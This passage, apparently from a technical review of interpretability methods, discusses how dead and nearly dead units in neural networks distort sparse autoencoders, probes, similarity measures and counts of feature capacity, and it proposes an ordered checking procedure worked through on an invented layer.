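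Dead latents are easier to miss in small samples. If a researcher scores 150 latents per SAE, as Cunningham and colleagues did, and draws them only from the live ones, each SAE yields 150 scores whether 1% or 90% of its latents are dead.

### When the SAE's own inputs include dead units

An SAE trained on the hidden units of an MLP block can also have dead inputs. They matter most for comparisons between encoder weights. If input unit j is zero on all the training data, the gradient for latent i's weight on it is

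∂E/∂wᵢⱼ = ∂E/∂aᵢ × (xⱼ − bⱼ) = −bⱼ × ∂E/∂aᵢ

where E is the training loss. Some SAEs, including those of Wang and colleagues, do not subtract b before encoding. In those the factor is just xⱼ, so the gradient is exactly zero and the weight keeps its random starting value. In SAEs that do subtract b, this holds only while bⱼ is zero. It starts at zero, even with centring, because a dead unit's mean is zero. It can then move for a while as the SAE corrects its initial errors, which changes the encoder weights without making them any more meaningful.

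The decoder's target for a dead unit is zero, so training pushes the live latents' decoder weights on that unit towards zero. Dead latents output nothing, so their decoder weights keep their starting values unless an auxiliary loss trains them. If the encoder and decoder share weights, as in the SAEs Cunningham and colleagues used, the decoder's gradient would also push the live latents' encoder weights on the dead unit towards zero.

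The leftover weights can seriously distort comparisons. Suppose 70% of the inputs are dead, as in some OPT-66B layers, and each encoder vector is initialized randomly with length 1. The weights on dead inputs then have a combined squared length of about 0.7. If training brings the weights on live inputs to a combined length of 1, the cosine similarities are as follows.

| Comparison | Live inputs only | All inputs |
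|---|---|---|
| A latent's encoder and decoder directions, identical on live inputs | 1 | 0.77 |
| Two SAEs with different random starts that learned the same latent | 1 | 0.59 |
| Two SAEs with the same random start that learned unrelated latents | 0 | 0.41 |

Leftover weights can therefore make identical latents look different and unrelated ones look similar. Weight decay removes these weights only slowly, for the same reason that a ridge penalty does in a probe. It is simpler to remove the dead units before training or to leave them out of the comparison. Comparing the decoder directions of live latents also avoids most of the problem.

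If bⱼ is zero, leftover weights affect the outputs only if the unit fires on new data, as with probes. When the unit fires, these weights add an arbitrary amount to every latent's sum.

Nearly dead inputs are harmless in ordinary training because they add almost nothing to the reconstruction error, but whitening scales up their variance to match that of the other inputs. In the earlier example of a layer with 1,000 ordinary units and 3,096 nearly dead ones, the nearly dead units account for about three quarters of the variance that the SAE has to reconstruct after whitening. The precautions for standardising therefore apply to whitening too.

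## What do counts of live units show about how many features a network can hold?

The number of live units in a layer limits how many independent dimensions its activations can fill, but it doesn't determine how many features the layer can hold. Researchers usually explain superposition by saying that a layer has too few dimensions for all the features. Dead units seem to contradict this explanation, since more than 70% of the units in some layers of OPT-66B are unused.

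The contradiction is weaker than it looks because overlapping directions cost little. Suppose each feature is a random direction across n live units, and k other features are active on the same token. Two random directions have a typical cosine similarity of 1/√n, so reading one feature with a dot product picks up noise of about

√(k/n)

relative to the feature's own signal. An MLP layer in OPT-66B has 36,864 units. With 100 other features active, the noise is about 5% if every unit is live and 10% if 70% are dead. Even at 10%, the reading for an absent feature would exceed half the normal signal only about once in 14 million tries. Losing units therefore makes each reading noisier, but it sets no fixed limit on the number of features.

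Real features are not random directions, so this is not an estimate of OPT's capacity. It also covers only storage. To compute a new feature, such as whether two conditions hold together, a layer needs units that respond to the combination, which dead units can't do.

### Too few patterns to detect

Voita and colleagues explained the OPT results by proposing that early layers mostly represent shallow patterns and have more units than they need. As evidence for dedicated units, they counted token detectors, which fire almost exclusively on one to five specific tokens and almost always when those tokens appear. OPT-66B had 5,351 of them, most tuned to variants of one word, such as "title" and "titles". The detectors in any one layer covered at most about 1,500 tokens, but different layers covered mostly different tokens, so together they covered over 10,000.

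However, OPT's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, and some 40,000 of them had no detector while many thousands of units were inactive, so the network had not run out of shallow patterns to detect. More detectors may not have been useful, since the residual stream already carries the current token's identity. In that case, the number of detectors is limited by the number of useful patterns, which is much harder to count. Voita and colleagues add that evidence of the dead units responding to very rare patterns would support their account. Their account therefore fits both units that never activate and units that activate very rarely, which makes it hard to test by counting dead units.

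### Units that training left unused

Alternatively, training may have left units dead even though there were more useful patterns for them to represent. The best evidence comes from Muon, because Dewulf and colleagues identified a cause of the dead units and removed it. Normalising the rows of Muon's updates eliminated the dead units and slightly lowered the loss of a model with 340 million parameters.

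Dewulf and colleagues also trained versions of that model with MLPs of different widths. Aurora, their optimiser that prevents dead units, had a steadily larger advantage over Muon as the MLP widened. We would expect this if Muon wasted more of a wider layer. But each width gives the model a different number of parameters, and Aurora changes the updates of all the units, not just those that would have died. The comparison also measures loss, so it doesn't show that wider Muon models had more dead units.

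Their benchmark results separate the two effects better. The table gives average accuracy on eight tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| Optimiser | Dead units | 340 million parameters | 1.1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | Yes | 45.6% | 56.0% |
| Muon with row normalisation | No | 45.8% | 55.5% |
| Aurora | No | 46.4% | 57.2% |

At the larger size, the model trained with row normalisation had no dead units but scored slightly below the one trained with plain Muon. Nearly all of Aurora's lead over Muon at that size came from one test, MMLU, where Aurora scored 38.8% and Muon 29.7%. Row normalisation scored 29.1% on that test, so preventing dead units can't be the whole reason for Aurora's gain. Judging by the loss, the units that die under Muon have some value, but these results don't show that the value is large.

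### The width of the residual stream

The residual stream, rather than the MLP layer, could also limit how many features a network can hold, in which case features would compete for space in the stream even while some MLP units are unused. Each unit adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the stream, so a block's output can't span more dimensions than the stream has, however many units the block contains. In OPT-66B, the stream has 9,216 dimensions. If 70% of the units in a layer die, about 11,060 remain, which is enough to write in every direction if their output vectors are sufficiently varied. The live units become fewer than the stream's dimensions only when more than 75% are dead.

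This resolves the contradiction between superposition and dead units, but it doesn't explain why the units die. The residual stream has the same width throughout OPT, yet all the dead units are in the first half. Extra live units would be useful even at a fixed stream width, because they would let the block respond to more combinations of inputs. Dewulf and colleagues' experiment with wider MLPs kept the stream's width fixed, and its results are consistent with this, though it has the confounds already mentioned.

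Failed training explains at least some of the idle units in the Muon models. For OPT, it is still unclear whether training failed or extra units were of little use in the early layers. Varying the widths of the MLP and the residual stream separately, and counting dead units each time, would help settle this.

### A count that depended on the background

A conclusion that Norton withdrew is the clearest warning against inferring capacity or complexity from live units. In an earlier study, Norton trained game-playing agents on top of frozen random encoders and found that the number of live units varied by game. Norton took this number as a measure of complexity, with more complex games keeping more units alive. The later paper compares the same counts with the offset.

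| Game | Pixels that change between screens | Median offset of the encoder's output | Live units out of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 6.3% | 27.5 | 1 to 11 |
| Breakout | 16.5% | 2.9 | 15 to 21 |
| Space Invaders | 31.5% | 1.3 | 35 to 44 |

Sorting the games by live units or by offset gives the same order. Pong has a bright background that hardly changes, which gives it a very large offset, while Space Invaders has a dark background and more movement.

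To separate the effect of the offset from that of the game, Norton trained agents on Pong with six random encoders, once on ordinary screens and once with the average screen subtracted. The subtraction reduced the offset from 23–33 to about 0.7. The number of live units, defined as those that fire on at least 1% of screens, rose from 3–6 to 59–63. The game, encoders and training method were the same, so the complexity of Pong could not explain the difference.

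Subtracting the average also changes what the encoder receives, so Norton ran a second test that left the screens unchanged and added a fixed vector to the encoder's output. Between 56 and 63 units stayed alive when the vector lowered the offset, but only 2 or 3 did when it raised the offset. Both methods also change the overall size of the layer's inputs, but whether the offset or the size is responsible, the count depends on something other than the game's complexity.

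The encoder's output contained most of the relevant information on both ordinary and centred screens. Norton used linear fits to predict the positions of the ball and paddles from this output. The fits explained 83% to 98.5% of the variance in each position on ordinary screens and 93.5% to 98.5% on centred screens. The layer could go from almost entirely dead to almost entirely live with only a small improvement in how well linear fits recovered the state of the game from its inputs.

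The task can still affect the count, but not in a consistent direction. In image classifiers with one output per class, harder tasks left fewer units alive in three tests. In classifiers with a fixed set of eight outputs, adding classes raised the median number of live units from 10 with two classes to 50 with 32.

### Playing well with three live units

Agents in Norton's earlier study reached expert play in Pong with three to eight live units. One with only three finished with a score of 18.8 out of a possible 21. The later layers get all their information through this layer, so about three numbers were enough to play Pong well, unless units below the counting threshold also contributed.

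If a network succeeds at a task with few live units, their number is a rough upper limit on the dimensions the task needs. A high count doesn't show that the task needs that many dimensions, as the centred Pong agents with 59 to 63 live units demonstrate. Three live units also don't necessarily mean three features, because one unit's output can take many different values.

Those agents took at least 8.9 times as many steps to reach an average score of zero as an agent with a trained encoder. In the newer experiments, every agent on centred screens reached a score of 18 within 5 million steps, while none on ordinary screens did within 50 million. We can't tell whether the extra live units made learning faster, because the large offset may also slow learning in other ways.

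Results on Breakout suggest that having more live units is not enough to improve performance. With centring, 30 to 37 units stayed alive, compared with 9 to 26 without it, but average scores changed by less than the difference between repeated runs. In Norton's small image classifiers, a larger offset left far fewer units alive, yet median accuracy rose from 92.8% to 96.4%.

In one of Norton's side experiments, the number of live units was a somewhat better guide than the layer's full width to how well networks generalised. Among 420 small networks trained on handwritten digits, the live count explained 69% of the variation in error on new images, compared with 59% for width (both on a logarithmic scale). The live count is still a poor guide to the complexity of a game.

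### Idle units and later learning

Idle units can matter for learning even when the network doesn't need them for its current behaviour. In Sokar and colleagues' Atari agents, removing units as they went dormant left performance unchanged, so the agents were not relying on those units. Recycling the units improved performance.

The recycling method ReDo gives dormant units new incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero. If a unit was completely silent, this leaves the network's output unchanged at first, but the unit can now learn something new. Recycling helped most when agents made many weight updates for each step of play. With recycling, they benefited from the extra updates instead of playing worse. The pattern also held with a larger network and with a second learning algorithm.

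These results suggest that dormant units are wasted capacity, but ReDo changes more than the number of live units. It gives units new random weights, which could help an agent adapt to changing targets. At the usual threshold of 0.1, it also resets some units that still have a small output.

Sokar and colleagues ran a related experiment with a larger confound. They trained two networks to imitate a successful agent, one newly initialised and one already trained, with many dormant units. The new network kept improving while the previously trained one got worse. But the networks differed in all their weights, so dormancy may not have been the cause. Norton also cites work by Lyle and colleagues showing that the number of dead units does not reliably predict how much a network's ability to learn has declined.

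A deletion test can't detect this kind of harm because it measures what a unit contributes now, while recycling measures what the unit could contribute after more training. For a researcher who only wants to interpret a frozen model, the current contribution is usually what matters.

### The dispute over interpretable neurons

If a layer has fewer units than features, some units must help represent several features, which makes them hard to interpret individually. Anthropic (2023) concluded in *Towards Monosemanticity* that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, and trained an SAE instead. Several later studies challenge that conclusion. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with MLP units as with SAE latents.

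Cammarata made the strongest version of the challenge in October 2026 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire. The essay divides each unit into two "neuron poles", the positive and negative sides of its activation. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata describes the audits as preliminary and notes that the numbers depend on how many weak activations are included and what counts as one job.

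Cammarata also argues that a network short of units learns to represent broader concepts, rather than combining unrelated features as the superposition account holds. One unit might respond to all cars, where a larger network would have separate units for different kinds. As evidence, Cammarata found that image classifiers spanning a 300-fold range of sizes were all broadly interpretable. If this is right, a layer with many dead units should represent broader concepts rather than combine more unrelated features. Training the same network with some of its units switched off from the start would test this more directly than comparing models of different sizes.

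In the companion paper, Tigges and colleagues report that most units in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B have either a single role or one role that matters far more than the rest. In comparisons with random text, their descriptions of units predicted with 95% accuracy whether a unit would fire in a passage. They also found that the strongest activations matter most, although removing weak double-negative activations damaged the model's reasoning, as described earlier.

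Shone and Dunlap asked the narrower question of how often a unit adds two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at the same time, and found this in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This measure doesn't count units that add unrelated concepts on different inputs. They also found that facts are usually spread over many units. The share of units that can be interpreted individually is therefore weak evidence of how many facts or features the layer holds.

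*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2026) reports that even the units most strongly linked to a concept also respond to other concepts, but that activations for different concepts tend to fall in different ranges, with little overlap. A single live unit might therefore distinguish several concepts by how strongly it fires, which is another reason not to equate live units with features.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, emphasises the choice of data. Interpretability is supposed to help researchers explain and anticipate behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and a unit that seems simple on ordinary text may do something else there. The same is true of a unit that seems dead.

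inneratom-ai also questions whether the apparent simplicity belongs to the units. Units in mixture-of-experts models look selective partly because the router sends each expert a narrow set of tokens. In two such models, grouping the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the units look almost as selective. inneratom-ai had not yet run this check on the model that Goodfire studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

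Dead units get little attention in this debate. Cammarata's summary of the essay, the abstract of the Goodfire paper, Shone and Dunlap's summary and inneratom-ai's post give no count of them. Cammarata's three categories add up to about 100%, so either the audited units included almost no dead ones or the percentages leave them out. Dead units would matter less for Shone and Dunlap's figure, because Shone and Dunlap count cases where a unit contributes something.

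### All units, live units or active units

In their deletion test, Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of 4,096 expert units in each layer, or 7.8%. The 4,096 excludes units in the shared expert, which they did not alter, and in the experts that the router did not choose. The table shows how the percentage changes depending on which units are counted, assuming each layer has 256 routed experts and one shared expert, with 512 units each.

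| Units kept | Counted as a share of | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| 320 | 4,096 units in the chosen routed experts | 7.8% |
| 832, including the whole shared expert | 4,608 units in the chosen and shared experts | 18% |
| About 550, ranking all of these units together | The same 4,608 units | 12% |
| 832, including the whole shared expert | All 131,584 units in the layer | 0.6% |

The 18% and 12% figures come from inneratom-ai. None of the four rows uses live units, because that would require a count of dead units, which is missing. The count could matter here because Jin and colleagues found collapsed expert layers in two other Qwen models. If this model also has collapsed layers, removing units from them would have almost no effect, and averaging across all layers would make the working ones look sparser than they are.

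The choice also affects how sparsity seems to change with model size. inneratom-ai's test allowed every model the same small rise in loss. In all four dense families, larger models needed more units on each token, but a smaller share of their total. The table compares the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models. The last row divides the average number of units needed per layer by the width of the residual stream, which is 640 in the smaller model and 5,376 in the larger one.

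| Measure | Gemma 3 270M | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Units needed per token | 14,000 | 286,000 |
| Share of all MLP units | 37.9% | 21.5% |
| Units needed per layer for each residual stream dimension | 1.2 | 0.86 |

The larger model needs about 20 times as many units in total, but about 30% fewer per layer for each dimension of the stream. Dead units could also explain part of the fall in the share of units needed. They would explain all of it if 43% of the larger model's units were dead and none of the smaller model's were, because both models would then need 37.9% of their live units. That many dead units would be surprising in a recent dense model, since Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5 have almost none.

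These measurements show how many units a model uses on one token, not how many features it can represent across all tokens. Whether a layer seems to need superposition to represent its features can depend on whether dead units are counted. For example, if a layer the size of those in OPT-66B represents 20,000 features and 70% of its units are dead, it has more units than features but fewer live units than features.

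| Denominator | Number | Features for each one |
|---|---|---|
| All units | 36,864 | 0.54 |
| Live units | 11,059 | 1.8 |
| Residual stream dimensions | 9,216 | 2.2 |

If a layer has more features than live units, some features must overlap, provided they are separate directions in the layer's activations. Counting every unit can hide this by making it look as if each feature could have its own unit. The live count is the right one for judging overlap, as long as it comes from the same data as the features. For features that later layers have to read from the residual stream, the right number to divide by is the stream's width.

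The number of units active on a token should be compared with the number of features present on that token. If 300 units are active and 50 features are present, there are six active units per feature. If the whole dataset contains 20,000 features, dividing that total by the 300 units gives about 67 features per unit, but this mixes a count from the whole dataset with a count from one token. The number of features is also uncertain, because researchers usually estimate it with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), whose dictionary may be partly dead.

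## Should basic checks come before mechanistic analysis?

Basic activation checks are worth running before any analysis that divides by a unit's variance, compares chosen units with random ones, or reports a percentage of a layer's units. They take little effort, and the errors they catch usually produce a believable number instead of an error message. The case for requiring them in all interpretability research is weaker, because many methods are unaffected and nobody has established what share of dead units is too high.

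### What the checks cost and catch

Firing rates, means and variances need only one pass over the sample. For each unit, a program keeps three running totals: the number of tokens on which the unit fired, the sum of its outputs and the sum of their squares. A layer of 4,096 units needs 12,288 totals, however long the sample. The offset can be computed from the same totals. The effective rank needs the full covariance matrix, which has about 17 million entries for this layer, but Simon and colleagues note that a single batch is enough to compute it.

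The totals need enough numerical precision because the variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average, and these two values can be nearly equal. For a unit with a mean of 1,000 and a variance of 0.01, they differ by one part in 100 million, which is too small a difference for single precision. The computed variance could be zero or negative, and a live unit could look constant.

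In the earlier made-up examples, standardising nearly dead units quadrupled one layer's participation ratio and cut the measured similarity of two nearly identical layers to 0.24, yet neither result looks like a mistake.

The OSU NLP Group's debugging notes for BirdMAE, a model of bird sounds, describe a similar problem with an outlier. One dimension dominated the residual stream, and SAE training worked normally only once the group recorded activations after a LayerNorm step. BirdMAE's developers never had to deal with the outlier because every use of the model's output applies LayerNorm first. The group recommends plotting a histogram of activations from 300,000 tokens and comparing it with one from a model known to work.

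*Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* describes a method that removes dead units and records how many there were before comparing two ReLU layers by when their units fire. The distance between two units is the number of inputs on which only one of them fires, divided by the number on which at least one does. The method removes dead units because the distance between two of them would be 0 ÷ 0, which would count as a perfect match under the paper's definition.

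Without the filter, dead units can make two layers with little in common look alike. The method pairs each unit in one layer with a unit in the other and averages the distances. Suppose 70% of the units in each layer are dead and pair with each other at a distance of zero, while the live pairs have an average distance of 0.8. The overall average would be 0.24, not far from the 0.17 that the paper reports for two networks trained on the same task.

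The counts still need to be reported after filtering. If one layer has 30 units left and the other has 10, the method averages over 10 pairs and ignores the other 20 units. The filter also removes units that fire on every input. This makes sense when comparing on-off patterns but would be wrong for a probe, because the size of their outputs can still vary. The paper's experiment used layers of only 32 units, so it illustrates the practice but doesn't show how well it works on large models.

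### Random networks as a null

Activity checks can't show whether a network learned the information that a probe finds. For that, a researcher needs a null, such as the same probe fitted to a network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to photographs of people in a dead fish. It proposes comparing a trained network with B randomised ones and calculating

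p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) ÷ (B + 1)

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01. Twenty are enough to get just below 0.05.

In the paper's first test, linear probes on every layer of BERT, an early transformer language model, told positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance. But no layer of the trained model was statistically distinguishable from 100 randomly reinitialised copies on the same test. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random networks. The other layers may still contain that information, since much of it is already in the token embeddings (the input vectors that represent words) and survives random layers.

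A third test predicted the coordinates of places from their names in Pythia-160M, a small language model. This time the null kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the later blocks. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance. Random blocks reduced this to about 38% by the last layer, and the trained model's final layers explained clearly more than 38%. Comparing the trained model only with guessing would have credited those layers with information they received from the embeddings.

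SAE scores have the same weakness. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs fitted to trained and randomised Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Many common scores, including automated interpretability scores, were similar for both groups, though the gap was wider in the smaller models. One other measure did separate the groups, because latents from trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, while those from randomised models still responded to only one or a few.

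*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) randomised parts of the SAE instead of the language model. In one version, every decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. These SAEs scored almost as well as ordinary ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on predicting concepts from single latents (0.69 against 0.72). However, this limit still leaves room for learning, because a direction can satisfy it with a learned component 0.6 times as long as the whole vector. When the decoder directions were completely frozen, one type of SAE explained 58% of the variance, compared with 85% for the ordinary version.

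These experiments show the need for nulls, but not an effect of dead units. Korznikov and colleagues scored only live latents, and they report that only 0.1% of latents were dead in their ordinary SAEs and 0.5% to 1% in those with a frozen decoder or encoder. All of these SAEs would have passed a check for dead latents.

Dead units could still complicate a random-network null in an MLP layer. If the trained layer has many dead units and the randomised one has few, the probe on the randomised layer gets more usable inputs, which makes the null harder to beat. The *Dead Salmons* paper also suggests randomly rotating the activations as a null, but this spreads the live units' activity across the dead coordinates. Counting live units in the original and null versions would reveal the mismatch.

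### Reasons not to make the checks compulsory

A dead-unit count adds little to many analyses. Units that always output exactly zero don't change principal components or linear CKA, and residual stream coordinates are rarely dead. For many recent dense language models, the count would be close to zero.

It is also unclear what share of dead units should cause concern. *Functional Similarity Metric* suggests that a share above "10-40%" may point to poor training or an unrepresentative sample. The first layer of Laguna-XS.2, with 28.6% dead, would fail a 10% cut-off but pass a 40% one. A single cut-off is unlikely to work for every method, since some are much more sensitive to inactive units than others.

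Dropping units after seeing the results creates a different risk, a higher chance of a false positive. Suppose there is no real effect, and a researcher tries five exclusion rules, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. If the five tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The analyses would share most of their units, so the true figure would be lower, but probably still above 5%. Choosing the rule in advance or reporting the result under every rule tried avoids this.

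Olah and Jermyn, in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, argue that interpretability is too young to rely on standard summary statistics. They cite Anscombe's quartet, four very different datasets with the same mean, standard deviation and correlation. In their group's work on dictionary learning, which includes SAEs, summary statistics made one technique look promising until someone inspected the features. *Dead Salmons* also exempts exploratory research from its framework.

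This is a good reason to look beyond a table of means and variances, but it doesn't count against looking at activations early, since plotting the outputs of an odd unit is also open-ended inspection. Olah and Jermyn add that a striking pattern is good evidence only if it couldn't have come from another source. In their example, a method for highlighting the important parts of an image can produce detailed pictures that mostly reflect the original image. Running the method on a random network is one way to test for this.

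Passing a check for dead units rules out some errors but doesn't show that the analysis is right. Activity is a poor guide to what the network computes, because a unit can vary strongly while its outgoing weights are all zero, in which case nothing later in the network uses it. Similarly, having few dead latents doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found the right features, as *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) also reports for artificial data.

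### Matching the remedy to the method

The table shows which problems affect each method. Most entries follow from algebra. The effect of large offsets on SAE training also has direct experimental support.

| Method | Exactly dead units | Nearly dead units | Large offset | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic probe | No effect on the training data, but leftover random weights may matter on new data | Can get very large weights, especially after standardising | The bias absorbs it, though gradient descent may be slow | Start weights at zero, require a minimum number of firings, centre |
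| Difference between class means | None | Very small | Cancels out | None needed |
| LDA, Mahalanobis distance, CCA | The matrix has no inverse | Can dominate the result | None, because they subtract means | Drop dead units, add a constant to the variances |
| Principal components, linear CKA, participation ratio | None | Very small until standardised | None if centred | Centre, and limit how far standardising enlarges small variances |
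| Cosine similarity between examples | None | Very small | Pushes most values towards 1 | Centre |
| ROME | The matrix has no inverse | Can carry most of the edit | The inverse steers the edit away from the mean direction | Add a constant to the matrix's diagonal |
| SAE training | Leftover encoder weights distort comparisons | Very small until whitened | Many latents start dead | Drop dead inputs, centre |
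| Comparison with random units | Makes the baseline too easy to beat | Same | No direct effect | Match random units on activity |
| Share of units used | Makes the share look smaller | Depends on the threshold | No direct effect | Report shares of all units and of live units |

### An ordered procedure

For methods that inactive units can affect, the following order keeps the work small:

1. Record each unit's firing rate, mean and variance on the data used for the analysis. For GELU and SwiGLU units, count outputs beyond a small cut-off in either direction.
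2. Repeat the count with another threshold and different text. testingthewaters suggests several unusual kinds for testing interpretability claims, including gibberish, system prompts, malicious prompts and invented patterns that the model must learn from the prompt itself.
3. Measure the offset and the effective rank to see whether centring or whitening is needed.
4. Silence the suspected units by fixing them at their averages. Measure the effect on the inputs where they fire, and compare it with the effect of silencing random units.
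5. Run the main analysis with and without the suspected units, using a rule chosen before seeing the result.
6. Report both results, and give any share of units as a percentage of all units and of live ones.

The first three steps use only recorded activations. If they reveal nothing unusual, a researcher can reasonably skip the fourth, which requires running the network again.

### The procedure on an invented layer

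Suppose a researcher claims that 50 selected units in an MLP layer can distinguish formal from informal text. The layer has 1,000 uncorrelated ReLU units, and the researcher records their outputs on a million tokens of web text. All figures in this example are hypothetical.

| Group | Units | Firing rate | Mean output | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 580 | 20% | 0.5 | 1 |
| Always active | 20 | 100% | 30 | 1 |
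| Rare but strong | 50 | 100 in a million | 0.0005 | 0.0025 |
| Rare and weak | 50 | 4 in a million | 0.000002 | 0.000001 |
| Silent | 300 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The number of inactive units depends on the rule used to define them and on the sample size. There are 300 silent units, 350 that fire on fewer than one token in 100,000, and 400 that are dormant at τ = 0.1. In a random tenth of the tokens, about 33 of the rare, weak units would never fire, so the silent count would rise to about 333.

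On a million tokens of code, 60 of the 300 silent units fire. A researcher who plans to apply the probe to code later should drop these units or start their probe weights at zero.

The offset is 5.5, almost entirely because of the 20 units that are always active. The probe's bias can absorb this, but a ReLU SAE trained on the same activations would start with about a fifth of its latents dead, so the researcher should centre the data before training one. The effective rank is about 601, or 60% of the layer's width, so the variance isn't concentrated in a few directions. Whitening would help little and would greatly amplify the rare, weak units.

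Next, the researcher fixes the units in each of the two rare groups at their averages, one group at a time. Fixing the weak units changes nothing, even on the roughly 200 tokens where one of them fires. Fixing the strong units raises the model's average loss by only 0.0005, but it raises the loss by 0.1 on the roughly 5,000 tokens where one of them fires. Fixing 50 random ordinary units raises the loss on those same tokens by 0.02. The researcher therefore keeps the strong units and drops the weak and silent ones, leaving 650.

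The probe reaches an AUROC of 0.84 on the 50 selected units, all from the ordinary group. A random set of 50 from the other 950 contains about 29 ordinary or always-active units. If each of those separates the classes by 0.1 standard deviations and the rest add nothing, the random set's AUROC is 0.65. Drawing the random set from the 600 unselected units that remain raises the number of useful units to about 46 and the AUROC to 0.68.

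The selected units' lead therefore falls from 0.19 to 0.16. Inactive units made the lead look larger, but most of it remains. The researcher should report both leads and describe the selected units as 5% of the layer, or 7.1% of the 700 units that fired at least once on the web text.
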